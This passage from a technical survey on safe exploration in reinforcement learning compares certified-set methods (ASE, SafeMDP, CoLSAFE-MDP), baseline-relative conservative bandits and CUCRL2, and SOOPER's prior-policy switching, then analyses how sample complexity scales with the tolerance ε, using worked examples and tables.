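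The optimistic path saves work because ASE practises only the movements that path requires, whereas certifying everything would mean practising every movement the agent could make. This exploration rule needs neither V* nor an escape probability.

It doesn't include a tolerance either. Suppose the optimistic path's estimated value is 0.1 higher than that of the agent's best certified policy, and ε is 0.5. The agent still tries to certify the path, although it could stop immediately. A designer could add the gap test, using the value of the optimistic plan as U and a pessimistic value of the best certified policy as L. In ASE, ε affects only how many observations of each pair the agent records.

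### Two tests of ASE

Roderick and colleagues tried ASE in two small simulated environments. The first is a grid with a central island of 7 × 7 cells and four islands of 5 × 5 cells, separated by single lines of dangerous cells. The agent can step or jump, but it slips to one side or the other 60 per cent of the time. It starts with the actions certain to keep it on the central island. The same action in two nearby cells counts as analogous.

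The second is a platform game with three islands. The agent jumps high from concrete, low from sand, and either high or low with equal probability from ice. Only concrete is good enough for the crossing, and a bad jump makes a dangerous state unavoidable before the agent reaches it. Actions are analogous if the agent takes them on the same kind of surface.

No existing algorithm offered both guarantees, so Roderick and colleagues adapted three ordinary methods by giving them the analogies. They then built safe versions of two by restricting the agent to the certified set. They also tested a version of ASE that enlarges the certified set in all directions. The average number of dangerous states entered over five trials was as follows.

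| Method | Grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Occasional random actions | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and the other safe versions | 0 | 0 |

The three ordinary methods had very large penalties for danger, which ensured that they would eventually learn a safe policy, but the agents learned by falling. Among the safe methods, ASE took far fewer steps that were more than 0.01 short of optimal. In the platform game, it practised mainly on the right-hand side of the first island, where the concrete is, while the safe version of R-max explored the whole island.

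Both environments suit the method well because the analogies are exact and even the rarest outcome is fairly likely, with a probability of 0.3 in the grid and 0.5 in the game. If the rarest outcome had a probability of 0.03, the same certificates would take about a hundred times as many tries as in the grid.

### Learning what is safe before maximising reward

Another line of work assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. For example, a rover knows that driving east takes it one cell east, but not how steep that cell is. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm, SafeMDP, and proves that it explores everything the agent can safely reach without getting stuck. SafeMDP ignores reward, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*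 (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a second phase, in which the agent stops enlarging the safe set and maximises reward inside it.

Each state has a safety value, such as the slope with a minus sign, which must not fall below a threshold. The agent predicts this value with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates unvisited states from measurements nearby and gives an error range for each estimate. The designer also supplies a steepness limit, the most that the safety value can change over one unit of distance. The agent can then certify a new state if

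lower bound at a certified state − steepness limit × distance ≥ threshold

If the lower bound exceeds the threshold by 0.2 and the steepness limit is 0.08 per cell, the agent can certify cells up to two cells away as safe. It must also be able to reach the new state from the current set and return through states that pass the same test.

In the first phase, the agent repeatedly travels to the state with the widest error range among those that might help enlarge the certified set. The phase ends when all these ranges are narrow enough. In the second phase, the agent plans with optimistic rewards, as in MBIE, but only within the certified set. Wachi and Sui prove that the agent stays safe throughout with high probability. They also prove that the first phase finds every state it could certify at the chosen accuracy.

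### Ending the safety phase early

Certifying the whole safe region wastes time if the best rewards are nearby. Wachi and Sui therefore let the agent check, during the first phase, whether it has reason to keep certifying states. The agent plans over all states that might be safe, assuming the highest plausible reward for uncertified states and the lowest plausible reward for certified ones. If the best plan moves from every certified state to another certified state, the first phase ends.

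This resembles the gap test but has no tolerance, so an uncertified region that might add only 0.01 to the agent's value keeps the safety phase going, whatever ε is.

The printed algorithm also restricts the agent too much after the safety phase ends. Suppose two neighbouring certified states, A and B, have rewards between 0.5 and 0.6 and between 0.4 and 1, respectively. The plan uses the lower bounds, so it moves to A from either state and stays there. If nothing outside the certified set looks better, the safety phase ends. In the second phase, the agent may enter only the states that this plan enters, here only A. If B's true reward is 0.9, the agent misses it for good. The designer can avoid this by letting the second phase use every certified state.

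Wachi and Sui give the tolerance for an early stop as

ε = G × (safety failure probability + reward error / maximum reward)

The reward error shrinks as the agent takes more steps, so stopping earlier gives a larger ε. This tolerance depends on when the agent stops, and the designer doesn't choose it. The first term alone can be large, reaching 0.5 when G = 10 and the failure probability is 0.05.

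The early stop made a large difference in a simulation on real Mars terrain, a 40 × 30 grid in which slopes above 25 degrees counted as unsafe. Rewards are relative to an agent that knows the whole map from the start.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Early stop, practical version | 0.81 |
| Early stop | 0.78 |
| Full safety phase | 0.49 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier method that pursues reward while exploring | 0.59 |
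| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

The full safety phase did worse than the earlier method because the score includes the time the agent spent certifying states, when it could miss out on reward. The practical version weights each uncertified state by the probability that it is safe, so states that are unlikely to be safe no longer keep the agent exploring. However, this version isn't guaranteed to be near-optimal. None of the methods took an unsafe action, but Wachi and Sui set the width of the error ranges by hand, so the test provides little evidence about the safety guarantee.

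### CoLSAFE-MDP and its threshold

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with an algorithm called CoLSAFE-MDP, which estimates a state's reward and safety value by averaging the measurements taken within a fixed radius. A new measurement changes only the averages nearby, so each update takes the same short time however much data the agent has.

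CoLSAFE-MDP keeps the two phases but ends the first with a simpler test. The designer chooses an error limit β̄, and the agent explores until the widest error range in its certified set is at most 2β̄. The tolerance follows in two steps:

1. Each estimated reward is within β̄ of the truth, so an optimistic reward exceeds the true one by at most 2β̄.
2. Over an endless run, these errors add up to at most 2β̄ × (1 + γ + γ² + …), so ε = 2β̄ / (1 − γ).

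For γ = 0.9 and β̄ = 0.05, this gives ε = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, which is a tenth of the ceiling if the maximum reward is 1. A tolerance of 0.05, as in the first example, would require β̄ = 0.0025.

The designer can't always choose such a small β̄. Averaging over neighbours hides real differences between them, however much data the agent collects, so the proof requires β̄ to exceed the steepness limit times the averaging radius. In the paper's tests that product is 0.08, so a β̄ of 0.05 would be too small. With γ = 0.99, as in those tests, the tolerance must be just over 16 or more, when the largest possible value is 100 for a maximum reward of 1. On a grid, a radius smaller than one cell would remove this lower limit on β̄, but the agent would then have to take separate readings in every cell.

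The test also checks a slightly different quantity from the one the proof uses. It measures the width of the *safety* value's range after intersecting it with all earlier ranges. If one range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and a later one from 0.5 to 0.7, their intersection is only 0.1 wide, which passes at β̄ = 0.05. The reward estimate may still be off by 0.1, and the true tolerance is then 2 instead of 1. To make the formula hold, the agent should check the current error bound directly.

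Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with Wachi and Sui's early-stopping method. On random 20 × 20 grids, both methods found similar rewards without violations. CoLSAFE-MDP needed more iterations but much less computing time. The researchers then used a 40 × 40 grid of Mars terrain with a slope limit of 29 degrees.

| Result on Mars terrain | CoLSAFE-MDP | Early-stopping method |
|---|---|---|
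| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward after exploring | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |

The first row can't be right as printed. The grid has 1,600 cells and a sixth of them are unsafe, so at most about 1,330 could be certified correctly. That is twice as many as the older method found, not "nearly three times" as many. Murali and colleagues also could not reproduce the older method's results with the settings published in 2020, so they ran it with different ones. The gain in speed fits the way the two methods work, but the gain in reward needs confirmation.

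### Finishing the safety phase or cutting it short

A complete safety phase can be extremely long. In CoLSAFE-MDP's worst case, the agent needs a fixed number of readings for every state and must cross the whole map for each one. With the settings of the 20 × 20 grid and β̄ = 0.09, this takes about 400 readings per state and 6 million steps in total. Murali and colleagues expect far fewer in practice, since each reading also gives information about neighbouring cells. Still, the threshold, like E3's escape-probability threshold, does not depend on how much the agent already earns.

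Stopping too soon can leave good states uncertified, and the formula for ε doesn't include this loss. With error ranges of width 2β̄, a state's lower bound may lie 2β̄ below its true safety value. The state is therefore certain to be enough to certify a neighbouring cell only if its true value exceeds the threshold by 2β̄ plus the steepness limit. On the Mars terrain that margin is at least 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24, so only cells with slopes below about 17 degrees are sure to get their neighbours certified, although the rover may drive on slopes of up to 29 degrees. A valley behind a ring of 25-degree slopes could remain uncertified. The agent would still count as near-optimal, because the proof compares it with the best policy inside the set it certified.

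Neither choice affects safety as long as the certificates hold, because the agent stays inside the certified set in both phases. When to stop then depends only on value, unlike in E4, where each further trip outside the known states may cause harm. But the certificates depend on what the designer supplied. If the ground is steeper than the steepness limit allows, every enlargement of the set may add a dangerous cell, and a longer safety phase takes the agent onto more of these cells. This risk favours a check like Wachi and Sui's, which tests whether certifying more ground could still increase value, with a tolerance added so that the agent doesn't explore for trivial gains.

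### When the best region is out of reach

Suppose the agent's certified states include the familiar one from the small example, which is worth 6. A region three unrewarded steps away gives a reward of 1 at every step, so going there would be worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. If the agent can't certify those three steps, its best permitted policy is worth 6. That policy satisfies a tolerance of ε = 0.05, even though it is worth 1.29 less than going to the region. A smaller ε doesn't help, because V* also excludes the region.

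Sometimes the route is dangerous. A rover that moves one cell at a time can't cross an unbroken line of cliffs, however much it knows about the far side. In other cases the route is safe, but the agent has nothing similar to practise on or its measurements are too coarse. ASE marks such a route as unsafe and plans around it from then on.

The requirement to return also excludes regions where the agent could stay safely forever but from which it could never get back. Roderick and colleagues call these regions "safe islands" and deliberately leave them out of the comparison. An island that seems to have no way back may have one that the agent hasn't certified yet. Once there, the agent could be stuck with poor rewards, unable to practise the exit because nothing on the island resembles it. To tell the two kinds of island apart, the agent would have to examine every possible way back before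 setting out, which may be impractical.

Exploring the certified set further won't open a region that can't be certified under the agent's assumptions. The designer can instead supply a larger starting set, a better analogy or a sensor that measures cells from further away, or accept some risk, as Moldovan and Abbeel did by setting their rover's safety level to 0.7.

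## Measuring against a trusted policy instead of the optimum

Many systems already have a working policy before learning starts, such as a company's current website or a factory's usual settings. The designer doesn't know V*, but knows this baseline policy's value from past records or can estimate it. The agent can therefore explore as long as its total reward stays above a set fraction of what the baseline would have earned, and follow the baseline otherwise.

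*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that this rule restricts only how the agent learns, whereas a CMDP restricts which policies count as optimal. The rule therefore leaves V* unchanged.

### An allowance for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a manager who wants to test new web pages without letting revenue fall more than 10 per cent below its current level at any time. They model this as a bandit problem, in which the agent picks one of several actions each round, receives a reward, and faces the same choice in the next round.

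Let μ₀ be the baseline action's expected reward per round, which the agent knows, and α the fraction the manager is willing to lose (unrelated to the α in E3's lemma). After every round t, the agent must satisfy

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

The difference between the two sides is the agent's allowance. Playing the baseline for one round adds μ₀ − (1 − α) × μ₀ = α × μ₀ to it. Playing an action with expected reward μ for one round changes it by μ − (1 − α) × μ₀, which is negative if the action is much worse than the baseline.

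The agent doesn't know μ for the new actions, so it uses a lower bound on each, calculated from the data and never below zero. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the action with the highest optimistic value. It takes that action in round t only if

sum of the lower bounds for all past choices + lower bound for the next choice ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

and otherwise takes the baseline action. If the lower bounds are valid, the true total is at least as large as the left-hand side, so the agent meets the condition. The rule counts expected rewards, so a lucky run of clicks doesn't enlarge the allowance except by raising the lower bounds.

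### Earning and spending the allowance

Suppose half of all visitors click on the old page and 60 per cent would click on a new one, although the company doesn't know this. Let α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Showing a visitor the old page then adds 0.05 to the allowance, and showing the new page subtracts 0.45 as long as its lower bound is zero.

The table shows how the rule behaves if the observed click rate equals the true one. The lower bounds come from Wu and colleagues' formula, with the error range halved because each reward is either 0 or 1.

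| Visitors shown the old page | Visitors shown the new page | Lower bound for the new page | Pessimistic total | Required total | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 283 | 100 | 0.31 | 172.5 | 172.3 | 0.2 |
| 289 | 500 | 0.45 | 371.0 | 355.1 | 15.9 |

At first, the agent must show the old page to nine visitors for each try of the new page. After 16 tries the lower bound rises above zero, and the agent recalculates the value of all its earlier tries with the new bound, so good results restore part of the allowance that exploration has used. Once it has shown the old page to 289 visitors, the agent never needs that page again. It has lost about 29 clicks compared with showing everyone the new page from the start, and the allowance of 15.9 would cover 35 tries of a third page it knows nothing about.

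Unused allowance carries over indefinitely. After 9,000 visitors to the old page, it has reached 450, enough to show the next 1,000 visitors a page that nobody clicks on. The company's total since the start is then exactly 10 per cent below the baseline, but it earns nothing from those 1,000 visitors. A manager who cares about each day's revenue needs to restart the count daily.

### What the caution costs

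A simpler approach is to run the baseline until the allowance covers the largest total loss an ordinary learning algorithm might cause, then run that algorithm freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret, the total shortfall from the best action, by about 1 / (α × μ₀), or 20 in the example. Conservative UCB only adds to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after n rounds is at most of the order of

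√(n × K × ℓ) + K × ℓ / (α × μ₀)

where K is the number of new actions and ℓ grows logarithmically with n. An ordinary algorithm already has the first term. Wu and colleagues also prove that, apart from the logarithmic factor, no algorithm can avoid the second term in the worst case, even if it has to meet the condition only in the final round.

The constants in Wu and colleagues' bound on the number of baseline rounds are large. In their simulations, the baseline has an expected reward of 0.5 and the four other actions have 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. For α = 0.1, δ = 1/10,000 and 10,000 rounds, their proof guarantees at most about 230,000 rounds on the baseline, which is more than the total number of rounds. In the simulations, however, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of the unconstrained algorithm, and not knowing μ₀ in advance made little difference.

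*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the same comparison where the available actions change from round to round, as when each customer is different. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a version that must satisfy the condition only at fixed checkpoints. Its allowance can fall below zero between checkpoints, which may suit a company that reports quarterly but not one that might run out of cash in the meantime.

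### From single choices to policies

In a Markov decision process, an action may earn a good reward now but lead to a state from which even the baseline does badly. Following the baseline from there may not restore the allowance.

In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) compare the expected total reward of the sequence of policies the agent has actually followed with the baseline's over the same number of steps. They chose this over three other measures. Long-run average reward ignores what the agent earns on the way to that average. Actual reward is too strict, since even the optimal policy can fall behind through bad luck. Expected reward over all the ways learning might have gone would be fair, but the agent sees only one of them.

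Their algorithm, CUCRL2, computes an optimistic policy as UCRL2 does and runs it for a stretch of steps if it passes a test. The test uses two properties of a policy: its long-run average reward per step, g, and its span, the most that the starting state can change the total. Over t steps, a policy's expected total is at least t × g − span and at most t × g + span. Substituting these limits into the condition gives

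sum over all stretches of [length × (g − (1 − α) × g_b) − span] ≥ (1 − α) × span_b

where g_b and span_b belong to the baseline. The sum includes the stretch about to start. For the optimistic policies, the agent uses pessimistic values of g, with a small correction for planning error. It doesn't know how long the next stretch will last, but the algorithm never lets a stretch exceed the previous one by more than one step, so the agent can test the worst case.

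The printed test omits the factor 1 − α for past stretches. Without it, running the baseline would never build up any allowance, and the agent might never explore. The proof includes the gain from running the baseline, so an implementer should restore the factor. The printed test also omits the next policy's span, which the condition requires.

Garcelon and colleagues assume that the agent knows the baseline's average reward and span, and that *every* policy eventually gets from any state to any other, which rules out traps. Under these assumptions, the agent meets the condition at every step with high probability. Its regret after n steps grows in proportion to √n, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for unconstrained UCRL2. The time spent on the baseline may also grow with √n, much faster than the logarithmic growth in bandits.

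In a simulated stockroom that holds up to six items, the optimal policy earns 0.603 per step and the baseline earns 0.565. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the condition, while plain UCRL2 often did during the first 15,000 steps, especially for small α. A larger α let CUCRL2 catch up with UCRL2 sooner. In these tests the agent re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data, which gives it a larger allowance, but the regret proof doesn't cover this re-evaluation.

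### Episodes, and the side door again

The comparison is easier when learning consists of episodes that all begin in the same state, because a bad episode then can't leave the agent in a worse state for the next one. The agent adds up the values of the policies it has run, as in a bandit problem. The number of episodes that use the baseline grows only logarithmically, provided every reward is at least some positive amount.

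Suppose the agent in the first example returns to the start state for each new episode and takes Work, worth 5.4, as its baseline. In the worst case, Side door is worth 5.238, which is 97 per cent of 5.4. With α = 0.03 or more, the agent may use the door every time. With α = 0.01, the required value is 5.346 per episode. Each episode of Work then adds 0.054 to the allowance and each use of the door takes up to 0.108 from it, so two episodes of Work allow one try of the door.

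This rule limits only lost reward. If the state behind the door damages the agent without lowering its reward, the rule doesn't count the damage. The designer can subtract damage from the reward, but a large allowance can still permit it.

### A prior policy that keeps costs down

SOOPER, the algorithm from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses its trusted policy to limit cost instead of lost reward. It works in a CMDP with continuous states and actions and learns in episodes. The trusted policy, called the prior policy, might come from a simulator or from recorded data. It may earn little reward, but it must meet three requirements:

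- Its expected cost from the start is at most the budget d under every model of the environment that the agent considers plausible before learning.
- From every state, its expected future cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy.
- It chooses its actions with some randomness, so that every action has a chance.

The first requirement is for safety. The other two are used to prove that the agent eventually performs well. The second is hard to meet because it covers states the prior policy may never have visited.

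Before each action, the agent calculates

discounted cost so far + γ^t × (pessimistic cost of taking this action and following the prior policy from then on)

If the result is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it hands control to the prior policy. The pessimistic cost is the cost that the agent's average model predicts, plus a penalty wherever the agent is unsure of the model.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and d = 1. After five steps, the agent has incurred a discounted cost of 0.4. It considers an action with a predicted cost of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.4. The total, 0.4 + 0.59 × 1.1 = 1.05, exceeds d, so the prior policy takes over. In a later episode, more data have halved the penalty. The total is now 0.4 + 0.59 × 0.9 = 0.93, which is below d, so the agent may take the same action.

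The safety proof works backwards from the moment of the switch. Each action the agent takes has passed the test, so switching to the prior policy immediately afterwards keeps the expected total within d. This holds only if the prior policy keeps control until the episode ends. The printed rule appears to repeat the test at every step, even after a switch, but the proof makes the switch permanent, and implementations should too.

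E4's escape policy has to bring the agent back to known states, while SOOPER's prior policy only has to finish the episode at low cost. Unlike E4, SOOPER also counts costs already incurred. Both limit expected cost, though, so SOOPER's test can also allow a small chance of a trap.

### Learning without a switch between two plans

An agent that often hands control to the prior policy might learn only how that policy behaves. SOOPER prevents this by training the agent in a simulation built from its learned model. Whenever the prior policy would take over, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would still have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch whenever it can safely earn more.

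The simulation also adds a reward bonus for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain. This bonus leads the agent to explore for reward and to gather data that shrink the penalties, so more policies pass the test. The method switches only between the learned policy and the prior one. It has no separate safety phase like Wachi and Sui's, and the agent never decides between exploring and exploiting.

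With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy SOOPER runs in each episode has an expected cost of at most d. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly from state to state, with known limits, and that the agent's error ranges are valid. A second theorem compares SOOPER with the best permitted policy, so here V* returns as the yardstick for reward. After N episodes, the total shortfall is at most of the order of

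Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the environment from that many episodes. The average shortfall per episode is certain to shrink to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. This holds for very smooth environments but not for all the environments one might want to model.

The bound also has a huge hidden constant, which comes from the third requirement. Suppose actions are single numbers between −1 and 1, and the prior policy varies them with a standard deviation of 0.2. The proof then has to allow for the best policy choosing some actions more than 10²¹ times as often as the prior policy does.

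### Tests of SOOPER

The researchers trained prior policies in simulations that differed from the test environment, for example in the length of a pole or the strength of a motor, then continued learning in the test environment. Starting from the same prior policies, they compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and with two standard CMDP methods that don't guarantee safety during learning. Across five tasks, SOOPER was the only method that always stayed within the cost limit. On each task, it earned about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit, or more.

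They also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit during learning and ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward.

Further tests changed one part of the method at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Goal made half as wide, with learning from scratch | No success within 200 episodes |
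| The same goal, with learning from the prior policy | Success while staying within the limit |
| The same, but with a hand-written braking policy as the backup | Safe, but slower learning |
| Simulated episodes no longer end at a switch | Costs remained high in the two tasks tested |
| Random disturbances of up to 0.25 added to actions between −1 and 1 | Safe, with no drop in performance |

The tests are better evidence for the design than for the theorem. In simulation, the researchers averaged costs over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit. They also measured total cost without discounting, whereas the theorem concerns discounted cost. The agent estimated its uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagreed, which doesn't guarantee that the true environment lies within the error ranges.

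### What each yardstick promises

| Yardstick | What the agent can promise | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value, as in E3 and the gap test | A final policy within ε of V* | Reward lost and harm done on the way |
| Baseline's reward | Total reward never more than a fraction α below the baseline's | Distance from V*, and harm that doesn't lower reward |
| Budget kept with the prior policy's help | Expected cost within d in every episode | Distance from V*, and the cost of single runs |

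An agent that follows the baseline forever satisfies the second promise. In the web-page example, it would lose an average of a tenth of a click per visitor, compared with the best page, for as long as the site exists. Beating the baseline isn't much better evidence that an agent is close to the optimum, since a page with a click rate of 51 per cent beats it but falls well short of 60.

The papers address this with a separate regret bound. The agent compares against the baseline to decide whether it may explore now, and uses an optimistic algorithm to choose what to explore. If the regret grows in proportion to √n, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. But the agent can't use the bound to decide when to stop exploring, because the bound doesn't show when its current policy has come within ε of V*.

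A designer can add the gap test for that purpose, and the baseline makes the test easier because its known value can serve as the lower bound L. In the stockroom, the baseline is only 0.038 per step below the optimum. With a tolerance of 0.05 in average reward, the agent could stop exploring and keep the baseline once it had explored enough to bring its upper bound down to 0.615.

### When the baseline is poor

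A baseline with a low reward doesn't always slow exploration. If only 10 per cent of visitors clicked on the old page, the required total would also be much lower, and the agent would need 144 visitors to the old page instead of 289. But the company would lose half a click on average for each of them, or 72 clicks in total instead of 29.

In Garcelon and colleagues' setting, a poor baseline can stall the agent for a long time. Each stretch on the baseline reduces the allowance by the baseline's span, which is 0.651 in the stockroom, and each step of the stretch adds α × g_b. At α = 0.1, a stretch must last 12 steps to increase the allowance overall. With the same span and a tenth of the reward, it would need 116 steps. A very small α has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues note that if α shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the agent can do only a fixed amount of exploration, however long the run.

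Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the baseline as the agent learns. When the test fails, the agent can take the action with the highest *lower* bound instead of the original baseline. If the bounds are valid, that action earns at least as much as the baseline. This improves the worst-case guarantee by at most a constant factor, but they prefer this version in practice.

A prior policy's low reward limits SOOPER less than its high cost does. In one task, the agent reached the best performance from each of three prior policies that differed in caution and initial reward. But if the prior policy's future cost is higher than the best policy's in some states, the agent may never reach V*. Suppose the best route passes through a narrow gap, after which the best policy would incur a further cost of 0.2 and the prior policy a further cost of 2. With a budget of 1 and little discounting, the agent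 can't enter the gap, because switching to the prior policy on the other side would exceed the budget. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, SOOPER then converges to the best policy among those that can always switch to the prior policy within the budget. Collecting more data doesn't remove this limit, so the agent needs a prior policy that incurs a lower cost after the gap.

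## How the tolerance changes the data needed and the risk taken

A designer who measures the agent against V* has to choose a tolerance ε, and a smaller ε requires more data. In E3 and E4, halving ε multiplies the worst-case number of steps by more than 32. The agent takes many of the extra steps in unknown states, so a stricter tolerance on reward also exposes it to more danger.

### Five powers of 1/ε

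Leaving aside the effect of ε on the planning horizon T, the worst-case number of steps in E3 is proportional to 1/ε⁵. The powers arise in three steps:

1. To keep the value of every policy within ε, Kearns and Singh require each estimated transition probability to be accurate to the order of ε².
2. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. An error of order ε² therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ tries of each action.
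3. The exploration policy's guaranteed chance of escape is only of the order of ε/G. The agent may therefore need G/ε attempts for each escape, and in the worst case an escape yields a single useful step.

Halving ε multiplies the number of visits per state by 16 and the total number of steps by 32. Bossens and Bishop use the same number of visits and the same escape probability, so the total number of steps for E4 also scales as 1/ε⁵.

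A smaller ε also lengthens the horizon T, which raises the bounds further. T grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but E4's bound contains T⁵. E3's bound contains T¹⁰ because Kearns and Singh use T times the maximum reward as the ceiling on value. In the first example, halving ε from 0.05 to 0.025 lengthens T from 53 to 60 steps and multiplies E3's bound by about 111.

### Getting down to two powers

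Two of the five powers of 1/ε come from the strict accuracy requirement. In the modern version of the Simulation Lemma, the error in value is proportional to the error in the probabilities, so an accuracy of order ε is enough and each action needs on the order of 1/ε² tries. The number of attempts per escape adds another factor of 1/ε, for a total of 1/ε³. *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010) reports that Li proved this rate for R-max in 2009.

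The last avoidable power comes from requiring equally good estimates everywhere, even in states the agent rarely reaches. In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) avoid it by making the number of tries an action needs proportional to how often the current policy uses it. A rarely used action has little influence on the policy's value, so a rough estimate is enough. If the policy uses an action w times per planning horizon on average, the action needs about w × m tries, which take about m horizons to collect, whatever w is.

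Suppose m = 10,000 in the side-door example. If the requirement is the same everywhere, the agent must reach the state behind the door 10,000 times, which takes about 333,000 passages. With the proportional requirement, it needs only 300 visits, which take about 10,000 passages. If the state is dangerous, the agent therefore makes about 33 times fewer dangerous visits.

The table compares the bounds for three states, two actions, γ = 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and ε = 0.05. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms.

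| Algorithm | Growth as ε shrinks | Effect of halving ε | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 1/ε⁵ | More than 32 times | 3 × 10²² |
| Delayed Q-learning | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times | 10¹⁴ |
| R-max, in Li's analysis | 1/ε³ | 8 times | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Mormax (Szita and Szepesvári) | 1/ε² | 4 times | 2.4 × 10⁹ |
| UCRL variant (Lattimore and Hutter) | 1/ε² | 4 times | 2.4 × 10⁶ |

The E3 figure is the number of steps before the agent halts. The others are the number of steps on which the agent falls more than ε short, which may occur at any point in the run.

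Mormax is a modified R-max that keeps collecting fresh batches of tries. It revises an action's estimates only if the action's value has dropped noticeably since the last revision. The estimates then need to be accurate only for the value functions that occur during the run, which removes a factor of N from the bound. The constants are still very large, and in the example, the formula in Szita and Szepesvári's pseudocode gives a batch size of about 110 billion tries.

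Lattimore and Hutter reduced the dependence on the horizon by taking variance into account. They illustrate this with a two-state process in which one state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives none. If the process stays in the rewarding state with probability p, an error in p changes the value by about that error divided by (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p has to be accurate to within 0.0005. A general bound on the error of an average then requires about 12 million visits at a failure probability of 0.05. But errors in p matter this much only when p is above γ, so the process rarely leaves the state and the outcomes vary little. A bound that uses the variance requires about 1.2 million visits.

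The proof assumes that each action has at most two possible next states and that the agent knows them in advance, as in the small example. Without this assumption, Lattimore and Hutter's bound has an additional factor of N. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning: from Clipped Pseudo-Regret to Sample Complexity* (Zhang, Zhou and Ji, 2021) later gave a bound of N × A / (ε² × (1 − γ)³) without the assumption or the extra factor, for sufficiently small ε.

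No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Lattimore and Hutter prove this lower bound for every policy, whereas Li's earlier one covered only deterministic algorithms. The 1/ε² factor is unavoidable because the agent has to distinguish actions whose values differ by about ε. For example, distinguishing click rates of 50 and 51 per cent takes about four times as many visitors as distinguishing 50 and 52 per cent.

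For problems divided into episodes of H steps, the best rate is N × A × H³ / ε² episodes, again with a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. One factor of H comes from the N × A × H combinations of state, action and step that the agent must learn about. The other two come from the variance of an episode's total reward, which can be as large as about H². Steier attributes one factor of H to the need for all H steps' estimates to hold at once, but that normally adds only a logarithmic factor.

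Recent work has extended the 1/ε² rate to other settings. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) claims the first 1/ε² bound for agents that learn only from the policy they are currently running that has no factor depending on which policies the algorithm produces. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) obtains the rate with an efficient algorithm when a limited number of features describe the rewards and transitions. Better algorithms may lower the other factors, but a designer who halves ε should expect to need about four times as much data.

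### Allowing small violations, or none

A cost budget changes these rates only if the final policy must satisfy it exactly. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) studied learning with a generative model, which is an oracle that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about (*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, 2025). A simulator can serve as this oracle, and the learner can query it without harming anyone.

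Vaswani and colleagues distinguish two requirements. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may exceed the budget by up to ε. The number of queries is then of the order of

N × A / (ε² × (1 − γ)³)

which is the same as without a budget. Under strict feasibility, the policy must stay within the budget, and the number rises to the order of

N × A / (ε² × ζ² × (1 − γ)⁵)

where ζ, the Slater constant, is the largest amount by which any policy stays under the budget. They also prove a lower bound showing that the strict requirement really is harder.

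The extra factors follow from an argument about mixing policies. To be sure of staying within the budget, the learner plans with a budget that is lower by some margin Δ:

1. The optimal policy may use the whole budget, so it may no longer qualify. A mixture that uses the cheapest policy with probability Δ/ζ does, because the cheapest policy is under budget by ζ.
2. Using the cheapest policy loses at most G in value, so the mixture loses at most G × Δ/ζ.
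3. To keep this loss within ε, the margin can be at most ε × ζ/G.
4. The cost estimates must be at least as accurate as the margin. Replacing ε by ε × ζ/G in the relaxed rate multiplies the data by (G/ζ)².

In the small example, suppose the budget is 0.05 and Work has zero cost. Then ζ = 0.05, and the strict requirement multiplies the data by (10/0.05)² = 40,000, raising the leading term from 2.4 million to 96 billion. With a budget of 1, the factor would be 100. A narrow safety margin requires more data because the learner has to place the final policy's cost precisely between the lowest achievable cost and the budget.

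The relaxed requirement takes less data to meet, but the "small" violations it allows are small only relative to the scale of rewards. With ε = 0.05 and a budget of 0.05, the final policy may have a constraint cost of 0.1, twice the budget.

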